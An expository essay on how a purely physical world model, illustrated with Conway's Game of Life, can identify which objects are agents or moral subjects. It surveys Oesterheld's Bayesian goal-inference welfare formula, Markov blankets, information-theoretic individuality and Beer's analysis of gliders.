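# Which physical objects count as moral subjects: defining agents without assuming them

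## Why a physical description of the world contains no list of agents

Philosophers also call a moral subject a moral patient, or say that it has moral status. *The Grounds of Moral Status*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines an entity as having moral status if it or its interests matter morally, to some degree, for its own sake, so that others can wrong it. If a dog is a moral subject, hurting it is bad for the dog's own sake, even if no one else is ever worse off, whereas smashing a vase, if bad, is bad only for its owner's sake. Hardly anyone now openly denies moral status to unimpaired adult humans, but people disagree about human fetuses, humans incapable of consciousness and great apes, and some raise the question for trees, species, ecosystems and even mountains.

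A moral subject need not be a moral agent, meaning someone who has duties to others and answers for what they do. An infant has no duties, but almost everyone thinks we can wrong one. In economics and computer science, "agent" often has a wider sense, meaning a system that acts on its surroundings in pursuit of goals. A fox is an agent in this sense, though it has no duties. People disagree about whether every agent in the wider sense is also a moral subject.

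Debates about fetuses, apes and trees start from things that everyone can already point to. A purely physical description of the world gives only matter, its arrangement and the laws it obeys, so we would still have to work out which parts are moral subjects. The computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld took on this problem in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models* (2018) because he wanted an ethics precise enough for mathematics and, in principle, for a machine. He started from preference utilitarianism, the view that we ought to satisfy everyone's preferences as far as possible, and found that its existing formal versions assume the agents are already identified.

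### What Harsanyi's sum takes as given

The classical utilitarian formula is short. Number the individuals from 1 to N, write U_n for how well things go by the lights of individual n, and add:

W = U_1 + U_2 + … + U_N

The best outcome is the one with the highest W. Each U_n comes from an individual's utility function, which assigns a number to every possible outcome (in the most general case, every possible history of the world), with higher numbers for outcomes the individual prefers.

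The economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known defence of adding up individuals' utilities in 1955. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) illustrates it with an example in which Ann prefers bananas to apples and apples to coconuts. Her utility is set at 1 for a banana and 0 for a coconut. Her utility for an apple is the probability a at which she is indifferent between a sure apple and a gamble that yields a banana with probability a and a coconut otherwise. Bob's utilities are defined in the same way. Harsanyi then assumes that individual and moral evaluations both obey the standard axioms for choice under uncertainty, and that whatever is at least as good for everyone, and better for someone, is better overall. These assumptions imply that moral value is a weighted sum of Ann's and Bob's utilities. Since the unit of each scale is arbitrary, we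 can build the weights into the scales and add the utilities.

The result is impressive given its modest premises, but it assumes Ann and Bob, along with their tastes, from the start. "Everyone" means the individuals the theorist has already chosen. In *Individual Utilities and Utilitarian Ethics*, Harsanyi openly treats the number of individuals in society as given, except when discussing the optimum population size. Even that exception concerns only how many people there should be and doesn't address what kinds of things count as individuals.

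The choice of who is on the list can change which plan is judged better. Suppose plan A gives Ann 5 and Bob 3, while plan B gives Ann 3 and Bob 4. Plan A has the higher total, 8 to 7. Now add a dog, with utility 1 under plan A and 3 under plan B, and plan B has the higher total, 10 to 9. Both sums are correct, so checking the arithmetic can't settle whether the dog belongs on the list. In a variant that Oesterheld takes from the machine ethicist James Gips, each utility has its own weight, so some individuals can count for more than others. The dog could then count for half, but someone would still have to decide to include it.

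Summing utility functions also requires a common scale. As Oesterheld points out, doubling a utility function leaves the preferences it represents unchanged but doubles its weight in the sum. He sets the problem of comparison aside. Harsanyi thought that we compare people by imagining ourselves in their place, with their tastes and upbringing. This may work tolerably well for Ann and Bob, but it presupposes that we know which things have a "place" to imagine.

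### Agents outside the world

Like utilitarianism, the standard formalism for rational action, the agent-environment model, assumes its agents from the start. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes a version in which time runs in steps. At each step, the agent sends the environment an action, and the environment sends back an observation and a reward. The two interact in no other way. The action can depend on all earlier actions, observations and rewards. The new observation and reward can depend on that same history and on the latest action.

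Demski and Garrabrant compare such an agent to a man playing a video game, who sees only the screen and touches only the controller. Their formal example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learner. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call AIXI a Cartesian dualist because it treats its own policy (the rule that picks its next action from past inputs) as safe from being overwritten by any event in the environment. The model therefore cannot represent a blow to the head that changes how the agent acts.

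Oesterheld also calls the model dualist, and at one point speaks of "consciousness-matter dualism". Oesterheld's target is a modelling convention in which agents are basic ingredients, not subject to physical law, and have utility functions that do not depend on how anything is physically arranged. The phrase is a little unfortunate, because dualism in the philosophy of mind is a thesis about what exists, either that minds are a separate substance, as Descartes held, or that experiences are properties additional to the physical ones.

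One can hold either without the other. A game theorist who thinks that people are entirely physical still uses the model every day, and this does no harm in economics, where everybody knows who the buyers and sellers are. A philosopher who takes experience to be a non-physical property can still place every brain inside the world and subject it to the world's forces. She may even believe that laws tying experiences to brains fix a list of subjects, but that list would not be part of the *physical* description. Oesterheld's complaint therefore does not depend on refuting Descartes, which would not supply the list anyway.

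Oesterheld asks for a non-dualist world model, in which everything, agents included, is made of the same stuff and obeys the same laws. Anyone who adopts such a model faces two questions that did not arise in the older formalisms: which objects are ethically relevant, and what is the utility function of a given object? Ethicists usually answer the first by appeal to life, personhood or sentience (the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad). Oesterheld thinks all of these are very hard to define for physical systems in general, at least as properties that a thing either has or lacks, which is partly why he looks to goal-directed behaviour instead.

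Some theorists of artificial intelligence have since moved the agent into the world as well, though for a different purpose. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) studies how an agent should reason once it is inside the world. Its agents form hypotheses about whole universes, themselves included, so they predict their own actions as well as their observations. This is a real departure from the video-game picture, but the history that such an agent predicts is already divided into actions and observations, so the theorist has already said where the agent is. The paper therefore doesn't address how to find an agent in the world.

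### A world made only of cells

To keep himself from smuggling agents in, Oesterheld works with cellular automata. A cellular automaton is a toy universe of cells, each in one of a few states, which all change together by one fixed rule. The most popular is the Game of Life, invented by the mathematician John Conway. It runs on an endless square grid on which every cell is ON or OFF and has eight neighbours, counting diagonals. The rule, as it stands in *The Existence of Software*, is this:

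- An ON cell with two or three ON neighbours stays ON. Otherwise it turns OFF.
- An OFF cell with exactly three ON neighbours turns ON. Otherwise it stays OFF.

When three ON cells sit side by side in a row and every other cell is OFF, the middle one has two ON neighbours and survives. Each end cell has only one and turns OFF. The cells directly above and below the middle each touch all three, so they turn ON. The row has become a column, and at the next tick the column becomes a row again. Players call this pattern the blinker. Gardner (1970) notes in *The Game of Life, Part I* that a single ON cell, or any pair, vanishes at the first tick. The glider is a pattern of five ON cells that reappears in the same shape every four ticks, one cell further along a diagonal. It seems to crawl across the grid, although no cell moves.

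Oesterheld prints one frame of a much larger pattern, a breeder, which travels across the grid and leaves a trail of stationary "guns" that each fire a stream of gliders. It is hard not to describe the breeder as reproducing, or the guns as shooting. But the frame does not specify whether the breeder is an agent, or each gun, or the whole fleet, or nothing at all, or what any of them would want. It is still a complete physical description, because anyone who has it and the rule can compute every later frame, and adding a list of agents would not change any cell.

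If anything, a physical description contains too many candidates for agents. Oesterheld calls any finite set of cells, together with their states at a moment, a "structure", whether or not the cells touch. A patch of ten cells by ten contains about 1.3 × 10^30 such sets. One of them may be a glider, but nearly all the others are scattered, unrelated cells.

In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, Orseau and Ring (2012) place an agent in the Game of Life, but they have to stipulate which cells it starts as and what its utility depends on. Without those stipulations, there are only cells. The agent starts as a square of cells, and its utility is 1 while a certain pattern inside it, its "heart", survives, and 0 afterwards. Gliders from outside can destroy the heart, so the agent must find ways to avoid them if it is to last. Orseau and Ring also concede that the boundary between agent and environment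 may blur or disappear as soon as the two interact, and that the utility function need not be represented anywhere in the agent.

Ruling out gliders as agents because only cells exist would also rule out Ann and Bob. Runestone Academy's *Realism* points out that hurricanes are only patterns of air flow, and that people, like gliders, do not keep the same matter over time. The philosopher Daniel Dennett's 1991 essay *Real Patterns* suggests a better filter, which is whether a pattern is useful. A centre of gravity and the centre of the smallest sphere around all the socks Dennett has ever lost are equally abstract objects, but only the first is useful in science. This filter would remove most of the 10^30 candidates, but it would keep hurricanes, which are useful patterns even though nobody worries about their interests.

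A more serious worry is that the grid is too simple to teach us anything about our own world. The difficulty of finding agents arises in our world too, though, because a complete catalogue of particles and their positions would not identify the agents. A few writers have proposed that our universe is a cellular automaton. Oesterheld does not rely on this, and he admits that someone would have to translate his account into real physics before it could apply to anything. The grid also lacks the cues we normally use to recognize agents, such as faces, cries and shared ancestry, and some of those may be good evidence rather than prejudice.

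### Reading goals from behaviour

Oesterheld uses another of Dennett's ideas, the intentional stance, to get from objects to goals. Taking the intentional stance means predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as a rational holder of beliefs and desires. For example, a chess player can predict that a program will take her undefended queen by assuming that it knows the rules and wants to win, without inspecting its code. Oesterheld reverses this inference from goals to behaviour and asks which goals would best explain what an object is like.

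Inference of this kind calls for Bayes' theorem, which in one line is

P(hypothesis | evidence) = P(evidence | hypothesis) × P(hypothesis) / P(evidence)

P(A | B) means the probability of A given B. Suppose a moth is seeking either light or warmth, and we initially think the two are equally likely. A moth seeking light would fly to a cold lamp nine times in ten, and one seeking warmth would do so three times in ten. If the moth flies to the lamp, the probability that it is seeking light rises from 0.5 to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15) = 0.75.

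The starting probabilities, or priors, matter more than this example suggests. Consider the hypothesis that the moth seeks light until midnight on Friday and darkness afterwards. Until then, it fits every observation as well as plain light-seeking does, and there are endlessly many hypotheses like it. A simplicity prior gives a lower starting probability to hypotheses that take longer to describe. In Wyeth and Hutter's version, a program l bits long gets a weight of 2^−l, so ten extra bits make a hypothesis 1,024 times less probable at the outset. Oesterheld proposes a similar prior for utility functions and uses it to build a formula for the welfare of any structure. He says that such priors are ultimately subjective. The length of a description depends on the language, and nothing in the grid gives us a reason to prefer one language over another.

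Anyone who wants to replace Harsanyi's ready-made list must therefore do four things. First, they must pick the candidate objects, which could be every finite set of cells or only those with some boundary of their own. Second, they must find a way to attribute goals to a candidate, or at least a test of whether it is an agent. Third, they must argue that agency brings moral standing. The physical facts can't settle this, because someone who ties standing to sentience can accept every fact about the cells and still disagree. Fourth, they must decide how many agents there are. This is easy with Ann and Bob but much harder on a grid, where half a glider is also a finite set of cells and a gun produces identical gliders forever.

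## Drawing a boundary around a candidate object

Suppose again that a moth flies to a cold lamp. We can infer that it likes light only because we have already drawn a line around the moth, which makes the light something it senses and the flight something it does. If we draw the line around the moth and the lamp together, we have one object whose smaller part moves towards its larger part, and no approach to explain. If we draw it around the left wing, most of the flight is something that happens to the wing.

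Biehl (2018), in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, takes agents to be entities that perceive, act and pursue goals. A single movement rarely reveals a goal, so we need a whole sequence of perceptions and actions, and we can't assemble one without knowing which thing it belongs to at each moment. Biehl therefore defines entities, actions and perceptions, and leaves goals for later work. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, work out when we can consistently interpret a machine with inputs, internal states and outputs as rationally pursuing a goal. They take the machine as given, but say that identifying one within a closed universe may require a definition of an individual or a boundary.

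### Admitting every set of cells

Oesterheld's policy is the least demanding. It admits every finite set of cells, which gives about 1.3 × 10^30 sets in a ten-by-ten patch. *A coarse-graining account of individuality* (2023) gives almost the same count for variables in general, with 2^n − 2 ways to divide n variables into a system and an environment if neither may be empty. Of the sets Oesterheld's policy admits in that patch, 2^95, or about 4 × 10^28, contain all five ON cells of a single glider.

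Any filter we apply before looking for goals might exclude a moral subject because of its shape. For example, requiring an object's parts to touch would exclude an ant colony. If we admit every candidate object, we can leave the sorting to the method that attributes goals, which may find no significant goals in a scatter of unrelated cells.

This method then has to do all the selecting, from far too many candidates to check. Many of them will differ only slightly, as a glider does from the same glider plus one distant empty cell, which makes it harder to count subjects later. A structure in Oesterheld's sense also covers only a single moment. If we allow for objects that last by letting candidates include cells from five successive frames, the patch yields 2^500 candidates, about 3 × 10^150.

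### Markov blankets

We could instead admit only objects with a statistical boundary. Two variables are conditionally independent given a third if, once we know the third, learning one of them tells us nothing more about the other. A Markov blanket is a set of variables that does this for the inside and the outside of a system:

P(inside, outside | blanket) = P(inside | blanket) × P(outside | blanket)

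A bacterium can be described by three ON/OFF variables: whether there is sugar outside, whether a receptor in the membrane is active, and whether the cell is making the enzyme that digests the sugar. Sugar is present half the time. The receptor matches the sugar nine times in ten, and the enzyme matches the receptor equally often. With sugar outside, the probability that the cell is making the enzyme is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Without sugar it is 0.18, so the enzyme is correlated with the sugar. But the receptor is a Markov blanket between the two, because once we know its state, the probability of the enzyme no longer depends on the sugar. It is 0.9 if the receptor is active and 0.1 if it is not.

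The neuroscientist Karl Friston built the free energy principle on this idea. He divides the blanket into sensory states, which carry influence inwards, and active states, which carry it outwards. Roughly, the principle says that if a system keeps its blanket and stays within a typical range of states, its internal states will vary with the external ones as if encoding an estimate of them. Its internal and active states will also change as if to keep a quantity called variational free energy low. Free energy is an upper limit on surprise, which is the negative logarithm of the probability of the system's sensory states. If this were right, the same mathematics would identify both a boundary and something with beliefs inside it, which no other method here does.

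Blankets are easy to find, however. *Design, Cups, and Blankets* (2026) defines the blanket condition in terms of a system's dynamics: the next state is a matrix times the present state plus noise, and the matrix has zeros wherever the inside would act directly on the outside or the outside on the inside. The Game of Life has no such matrix, but it satisfies the same condition almost everywhere. Since cells act directly only on their neighbours, a ring one cell thick stops any direct influence between its inside and outside. A patch of ten by ten cells contains 204 squares with sides of three cells or more. The border of every one is a blanket in this sense, whether the square holds a glider, half a glider or nothing.

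Whether there is a blanket also depends on which variables we choose. Suppose our instrument misreads the receptor one time in ten, and our model uses the reading instead of the receptor. When the reading is "active", the probability of the enzyme is about 0.89 with sugar and 0.50 without. The enzyme still depends on the sugar once we know the reading, so the model no longer has that blanket, although the bacterium hasn't changed.

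In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, Bruineberg and colleagues (2022) distinguish "Pearl blankets" (after the computer scientist Judea Pearl), which are tools for reasoning within a statistical model, from "Friston blankets", which are supposed to be real boundaries between an agent and its world. They argue that the mathematics establishes only Pearl blankets, and that getting to Friston blankets requires further assumptions. In *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy*, Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston (2022) reply that the free energy principle is a theory about models, and that using it properly does not confuse a model with the thing it models. That seems a fair defence of the principle as a modelling method. But if the blanket belongs to a description, someone has to choose the description first, so the blanket can't give us what we wanted here, a boundary that doesn't depend on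 that choice.

In *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2021) showed that different papers define a Markov blanket in ways that are not equivalent. They also gave counterexamples to the original result that was meant to justify describing systems as making inferences. Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2021) replied that the critique concerned an early formulation, and discussed how well the argument holds for systems in which each part directly influences only a few others. So the principle may hold for a narrower class of systems. Either way, the 204 squares are a problem for it unless we have another way to tell which blankets matter.

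A glider raises a further difficulty because it moves. Biehl complained in his thesis that Friston's blankets pick out an object at one moment but don't determine which object at the next moment is the same one. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (Beck and Ramstead, 2025) has since proposed an algorithm for blankets that move. The algorithm labels every observed element as internal, external or blanket, and lets the labels change over time. An element can't go straight from internal to external, and the probability that its label changes depends only on the boundary variables. The algorithm identifies a travelling wave, for instance, as a moving blanket. In principle, a cell in a glider's path could start as external, join the blanket as the glider arrives and leave it afterwards.

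This algorithm can handle boundaries that move, but it doesn't reduce the surplus of objects that have boundaries. *Design, Cups, and Blankets*, which uses the algorithm to think about product design, notes that it finds whichever blanket the data support most strongly, without guidance about what that blanket should mean or do. The paper's worked example is a cup, whose blanket is its surface. That is a good boundary, but nobody thinks a cup has interests.

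### How well a system predicts itself

In *The information theory of individuality*, Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2020) propose that an individual carries information from its own past into its own future. They avoid defining individuals by their membranes because they want a procedure that visitors to another planet could use without knowing what kind of life to expect, and they don't want to rule out ant colonies or microbial mats in advance.

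Entropy, H, measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1, and a coin that always lands heads has an entropy of 0. The mutual information I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X) is the amount by which knowing X reduces our uncertainty about Y. If S_n and E_n are the states of the system and the environment at step n, the main measures are:

- A* = I(S_n+1 ; S_n), or how much the system's present state tells us about its next one. Krakauer and colleagues call this organismal individuality.
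- A = I(S_n+1 ; S_n | E_n), or how much the system's present state adds if we already know the environment. They call this colonial individuality.
- nC = I(S_n+1 ; E_n | S_n), or how much the environment adds if we already know the system. This is environmental determination.

Even single-bit systems can show how the measures differ. In each row below, the system and the environment start as independent fair coin tosses, and the values shown are for the state after the first step.

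| How the system gets its next state | A* | A | nC |
|---|---|---|---|
| It keeps its present state, whatever the environment does | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| It copies an environment that is random at every step | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| It copies an environment that never changes | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| It flips if a random environment is ON and otherwise stays the same | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The system that copies an unchanging environment gets the maximum score on A* although it contributes nothing of its own. Krakauer and colleagues similarly found that, in their two-unit model, A* could be high while A and nC were low when the environment had a memory. They interpret this as the system having adapted to its surroundings and internalized them. That may be right for an organism, but a jelly in a mould also keeps its shape because the mould does. The system that keeps its state regardless of its environment could be a stone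 that stays the way it landed. A high score is therefore some evidence of persistence but little evidence of agency.

The scores also don't determine where to put the boundary. If we treat two unrelated stones as one system, A* rises from 1 bit to 2. Krakauer and colleagues prove that A* and A can never fall when the system takes in more of its environment, and they concede that finding a precise boundary would require a penalty on size. The boundary then depends on the penalty, and nothing in the cells determines what the penalty should be. *Information dynamics and the emergence of high-order individuality in ecosystems* (2025), which applies the idea to groups of species, counts a group as an individual if it predicts its own future better than any of its parts and if any addition makes the prediction worse. Since additions never lower A*, a test of this kind has to penalize size somehow.

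This approach has another problem with gliders. In *Individuality from information and intervention*, Doubrovinski (2026) interprets its candidates as fixed sets of variables, compared from one step to the next. A fixed block of nine cells holds a glider for a few ticks and is then empty, so its score describes that part of the grid rather than the glider.

### Patterns that extend through time

Biehl's solution is to make time part of the candidate. One of his patterns might consist of one cell being ON at the first tick, its neighbour being ON at the second, and so on. A pattern is an entity if every part of it makes every other part more probable. To test this, cut the pattern into pieces and compare the probability of the whole with what it would be if the pieces were independent:

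log2 [ P(whole) / (P(piece 1) × P(piece 2) × …) ]

For each possible way of cutting a pattern into parts, we can measure how much more likely the whole pattern is than it would be if the parts occurred independently. Biehl calls the lowest of these values the pattern's complete local integration, and the pattern is an entity if this value is above zero. The reasoning is that half an organism is much rarer than a whole one, so finding one half makes the other more likely.

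We can also apply Biehl's integration measure to the bacterium. The pattern "sugar present, receptor active, enzyme in production" has a probability of 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.405. Separating the sugar from the other two variables gives a ratio of 0.405 / (0.5 × 0.45) = 1.8, or about 0.85 bits, and no other cut gives less. The pattern is therefore an entity that includes the sugar. The blanket left the sugar outside, but Biehl's measure groups it with the enzyme because the two so often occur together, so the same facts about the three variables support either boundary.

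Biehl's approach has an advantage when similar objects meet. If two gliders collide and one comes out, a method that analyzes each frame separately cannot determine whether it is one of the original two. Biehl's patterns extend over time, so one that runs through the collision already includes the object before and after it, and no matching between frames is needed. But Biehl says that soap bubbles also pass his test, and he worked out the entities only for chains of two variables. The computation is infeasible for large systems without big approximations.

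### Which cells belong to the glider?

With rows numbered from the top and columns from the left, a glider heading down and to the right goes through these steps:

| Tick | ON cells (row, column) |
|---|---|
| 0 | (1,2) (2,3) (3,1) (3,2) (3,3) |
| 1 | (2,1) (2,3) (3,2) (3,3) (4,2) |
| 2 | (2,3) (3,1) (3,3) (4,2) (4,3) |
| 3 | (2,2) (3,3) (3,4) (4,2) (4,3) |
| 4 | (2,3) (3,4) (4,2) (4,3) (4,4) |

When the glider returns to its original shape at tick 4, only one of its original cells, (2,3), is ON. By tick 8, none of the original cells are ON.

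Beer (2014), in *The Cognitive Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life*, thinks the glider includes more than its five ON cells. Those cells make the right transitions only if all the other cells next to them are OFF, so he counts the OFF cells as part of the glider and as a kind of boundary around it. At tick 0, the glider therefore has 22 cells, 5 ON and 17 OFF. By tick 16, it no longer occupies any of those 22 cells.

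Beer can still call it the same glider because he follows the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, who distinguish a thing's organization from its structure. The organization is the set of relations that make it the kind of thing it is. The structure is its actual components at a given time, which is not what Oesterheld means by the word. A living system's organization is autopoietic, or self-producing, because a network of processes makes the components whose interactions keep the network going. The glider's cells are replaced by others, but each arrangement produces the next one in the cycle. Of the 512 possible patterns in a three-by-three square, 16 behave as gliders: two basic shapes, the "wedge" and the "rocket", each in four orientations and two mirror images.

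Beer then tested what a glider can survive. A glider is surrounded by 24 cells, and he ran all 2^24 settings of those cells, nearly 17 million, against each of the two shapes. The wedge was destroyed in 99.57% of settings and the rocket in 99.87%. The rest left a glider, sometimes facing a different way. Maturana and Varela call the set of interactions that a thing can survive its cognitive domain, though Beer admits that this uses "cognitive" broadly. Life and death are therefore well defined for a glider without anyone deciding from outside what it needs.

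In *Deriving The Intrinsic Viability Constraint of an Emergent Individual from First Principles*, Beer, McShaffrey and Gaul (2024) later mapped the network, which has 352 processes linked by 5,912 dependencies. Thirty-two of the processes feed nothing back into the network, and Beer and colleagues treat them as waste that the glider sheds as it moves. They also found that the cells that matter for the glider's survival change from tick to tick, depending on the move it is making, and that some of them belong to the environment. So even with the network fully mapped, the set of cells that keep the glider going is not the same as the glider.

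This analysis teaches us a lot about gliders, but Beer began with an object that people had already noticed and named. That fits Maturana and Varela's view that a unity arises when a community of observers draws a distinction, but it is a problem for anyone who wants the physics to determine which objects count. As Biehl points out, Beer gives no formal definition of which patterns count in general, and cases where a network breaks down briefly and then recovers are difficult. Beer's condition also admits many patterns. Turney (2020) reports in *Evolution of Autopoiesis and Multicellularity in the Game of Life* that Beer found that the blinker and the block, a square of four ON cells that never changes, both satisfy it. Turney believes that every stable, oscillating or travelling pattern does too, though he has no proof.

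### Identical copies

A gun's gliders are all alike, so their contents don't make them two objects rather than one. Doubrovinski tests whether such copies are separate by changing one and checking whether this later affects the other. He shows that a record of what happened cannot replace this test, using two universes in which each cell holds a left bit and a right bit. In both, the left bits hold the same message at two distant places, and all the right bits are 0. In one universe, the rules never change any bit. In the other, the right bits move one cell along at every tick, but because they are all 0, the two universes have identical histories. Yet if we set some right bits to 1 at the first copy of the message, the change reaches the second copy only in the universe where right bits move.

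Doubrovinski defines a lineage as a series of regions, one per tick, whose contents change by only a few bits at each step and which carry most disturbances forward in recoverable form. He can apply this definition to the ship of Theseus, whose owner replaces the planks one by one while somebody stores the old ones and builds a second ship from them. Before any plank is removed, a change to any part of the ship carries through into both later ships, so there is one individual. Once the planks are apart, a change to the stored ones affects only the rebuilt ship, and a change to the hull affects only the repaired one. One individual has become two, and he thinks there is no further fact about which of them is the original.

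A glider probably would not count as a lineage under a strict threshold. If we replaced the glider with a single ON cell or an isolated pair of ON cells, the replacement would vanish immediately, and no later state would show which one we had used. The Game of Life erases a lot of information in this way. Doubrovinski's main theorem is about a different automaton, the parity rule, under which a cell turns ON if an odd number of its four nearest neighbours are ON.

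His method also considers regions of every size, which produces a nested structure, like cells within organisms within colonies. To pick out special sizes, he looks for regions whose future depends on their own contents and hardly at all on the cells just around them, which is a blanket defined by intervention. No region stands out under the parity rule, because it copies every pattern equally well. He suspects that a rule that makes some regions clearly stand out would need membranes that repair themselves after damage, but he has not yet built one.

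## Inferring a structure's preferences with Bayes' theorem

Oesterheld does not need to settle these disputes about boundaries first, because he uses a probability to separate the sets of cells that have goals from the rest. He published the construction online in September 2015, and the journal *Synthese* printed it in 2016. The 2018 text has only minor differences.

### Cells, histories and utility functions

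The worlds in the paper are a little more general than the Game of Life. Each has a set C of cells, a finite set S of states that a cell can be in, and a function d that maps the state of the whole world at one step to its state at the next. The cells don't have to form a grid, and a cell's next state can depend on more than its neighbours. In the Game of Life, C is the set of squares in the grid, S contains ON and OFF, and d applies Conway's rule to every square.

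A history h is the full sequence of world states. It begins with h(0), and every later state follows the rule h(n) = d(h(n−1)). Because d is deterministic, the starting state fixes the whole history.

A utility function u assigns a number u(h) to an entire history h, so it can represent almost any preference, such as for a certain cell to be ON at step 50, for two gliders never to collide, or for a pattern to reappear long after it has died out.

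### The hypothetical chooser

To explain how we could tell which utility function belongs to a given structure, Oesterheld begins with how we might study a very odd organism. We could put it into different environments and watch what it does to them. If some quantity goes up each time, increasing it may be part of what the organism wants. But some quantities, such as physical entropy (roughly, disorder), go up whether the organism is there or not. Other candidate goals are so complicated or specific that we would hesitate to attribute them to anything.

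He captures all this with P(u | str@i), the probability that u is the structure's goal, given that the structure str exists at step i. He admits that it is hard to say what this is a probability of. In a purely physical world there is only the structure, with no "true intention" behind it for us to be right or wrong about. His solution is to treat two statements as equivalent: that u is the goal of the structure, and that somebody who wanted to maximize u chose the structure. Nobody really chose it, but the second statement describes a process that could have produced what we see, so we can apply Bayes' theorem:

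P(u | str@i) = P(str@i | u) × P(u) / P(str@i)

The prior, P(u), is higher for utility functions with short descriptions. The likelihood, P(str@i | u), is the probability that an approximately rational chooser who wants to maximize u would pick this structure from all those that could occupy the same cells at step i. To get P(str@i), we multiply the likelihood by the prior for each utility function and add the results.

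The step i matters because the same structure can occur many times. A blinker, for example, looks the same at step 0 and step 2. If both occurrences had to share a utility function over the whole history, neither could care about itself without caring equally about the other. Oesterheld considered letting each structure's utility depend only on what happens from its own step onwards, but rejected this because some decision theorists think that what an agent does now can make a difference to the past.

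The argument is weakest where it infers the structure's own goal from a chooser's goal. Someone who wanted to drive nails would choose a hammer, yet we don't think hammers want anything. An animal's goal can also conflict with the chooser's. Breeders have selected some chickens to grow so fast that they struggle to walk, and the goal of producing meat explains such a body better than any goal of the chicken's. One could reply that the chooser picks the whole structure, including the brain, and that a brain so good at avoiding pain would be a strange choice for someone who wanted meat. This reply may well work for chickens, but it requires us to decide which parts of the animal are better evidence of its goal.

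### A thousand possible structures

Imagine a set of cells that can hold 1,000 different structures, and only two hypotheses about the chooser. With a prior of 0.2, the chooser wants to maximize u. With a prior of 0.8, it is indifferent, so its utility function gives every history the same number and it picks at random. Each structure then has a likelihood of 0.001 under indifference. A chooser with goal u picks at random from the structures that serve u best. If there are ten of those, each has a likelihood of 0.1, and the posterior probability of u for any of the ten is

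0.2 × 0.1 / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.001) = 0.02 / 0.0208 ≈ 0.96

| Structures that serve u equally well | Likelihood of each, given u | Posterior probability of u |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.96 |
| 500 | 0.002 | 0.33 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.20 |

In the first case, the probability of u is 0 for the other 990 structures, and the probability of indifference is 1. This is a little too strict, since even a rational chooser might make a mistake. If it picks one of the 990 one time in ten, the probability of u is still about 0.96 for the good structures and 0.02 for the bad ones.

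The last row is the case of entropy. If entropy rises whichever structure we put in, its rise around this one is no evidence that this structure prefers rising entropy. The likelihood is the same under both hypotheses, so the probability doesn't change.

The probability that a structure wants entropy to rise doesn't necessarily fall, though, which makes the construction weaker than it looks. Whether we attribute this wish to everything depends on the prior, and "increase entropy" isn't an especially long description, so its prior need not be very low. Suppose indifference has a prior of 0.7, entropy 0.1, and some third goal, which ten structures serve, the remaining 0.2. A scatter of cells that isn't one of the ten then has a probability of 0.0001 / 0.0008 = 0.125 of wanting entropy to rise. This is higher than the prior of 0.1 because ruling out the third goal makes both of the others more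 probable.

The same arithmetic works on a small piece of the Game of Life. A square of two cells by two can hold 16 structures. If everything around it is OFF, a square with at most two ON cells is empty after one tick. With three ON cells, the fourth turns ON and the square becomes the block, which never changes. With four, it is already the block. Five of the 16 structures therefore last forever, in the sense that some cell in the square is always ON. With the same priors as before, the probability that the block has the goal of lasting forever is 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.05), or about 0.44. That is a sizeable increase from 0.2 for a structure that never changes.

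The block's survival also depends on the cells around it being OFF. A passing glider could destroy the block, and some pairs of ON cells would survive with the right neighbours. Oesterheld places his odd organism in several environments, but his equation has no term for the environment, so anyone calculating the likelihood must first decide what the chooser expects to find nearby.

### From goals to welfare

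The welfare of a structure is the average of all possible utility functions, each weighted by its probability of being the structure's goal:

U_str@i = Σ_u P(u | str@i) × u(h)

If a structure has a 0.96 probability of wanting u, and the history achieves u to degree 0.7, u contributes about 0.67 to the structure's welfare. Oesterheld calls the probability-weighted average over possible goals "expected utility", but warns that there is no actual utility for it to estimate.

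The value of a whole history is then the sum over all steps, and over all the structures that exist at each step:

W(h) = Σ_i Σ_str@i Σ_u P(u | str@i) × u(h)

This sum has a term for every finite set of cells at every step, so it doesn't need a list of individuals as Harsanyi's does. It therefore counts overlapping structures separately, and because it is infinite, its value can depend on the order in which we add the terms. Most of these structures are scattered cells, for which only constant utility functions should get a high probability. Oesterheld calls these "don't care" functions because they rank all histories equally. We don't have to decide whether a structure is an agent, because the more likely it is to be indifferent, the less weight its other possible goals get.

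Oesterheld treats a structure's possible utility functions as mutually exclusive, so their probabilities add up to 1. A person who wants both music and money must then have a single utility function that covers both, or else the probability is split between the two. Oesterheld could instead have let a structure have several separate utility functions or none, as a patient can have several diseases or none. The probabilities would then not need to add up to 1, and a structure with many goals could count for more.

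### What is indifference worth?

Constant functions can affect how histories compare in total welfare, though they clearly don't affect a single chooser's decisions. Oesterheld calls them irrelevant to decisions and doesn't discuss the total, but the effect follows from the formulas above. Let c be the value of a constant function, which can be any number. A structure that is certainly indifferent then has a welfare of c, and one with a probability of 0.96 for u has a welfare of 0.96 × u(h) + 0.04 × c. If different histories contain different structures, c doesn't cancel out when we compare them.

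Oesterheld thinks that an interval such as 0 to 1 is especially suitable for utilities. On that scale, the welfare of a structure would be:

| Value of c | Scattered cells | Agent whose goal succeeds | Agent whose goal fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.96 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.04 |

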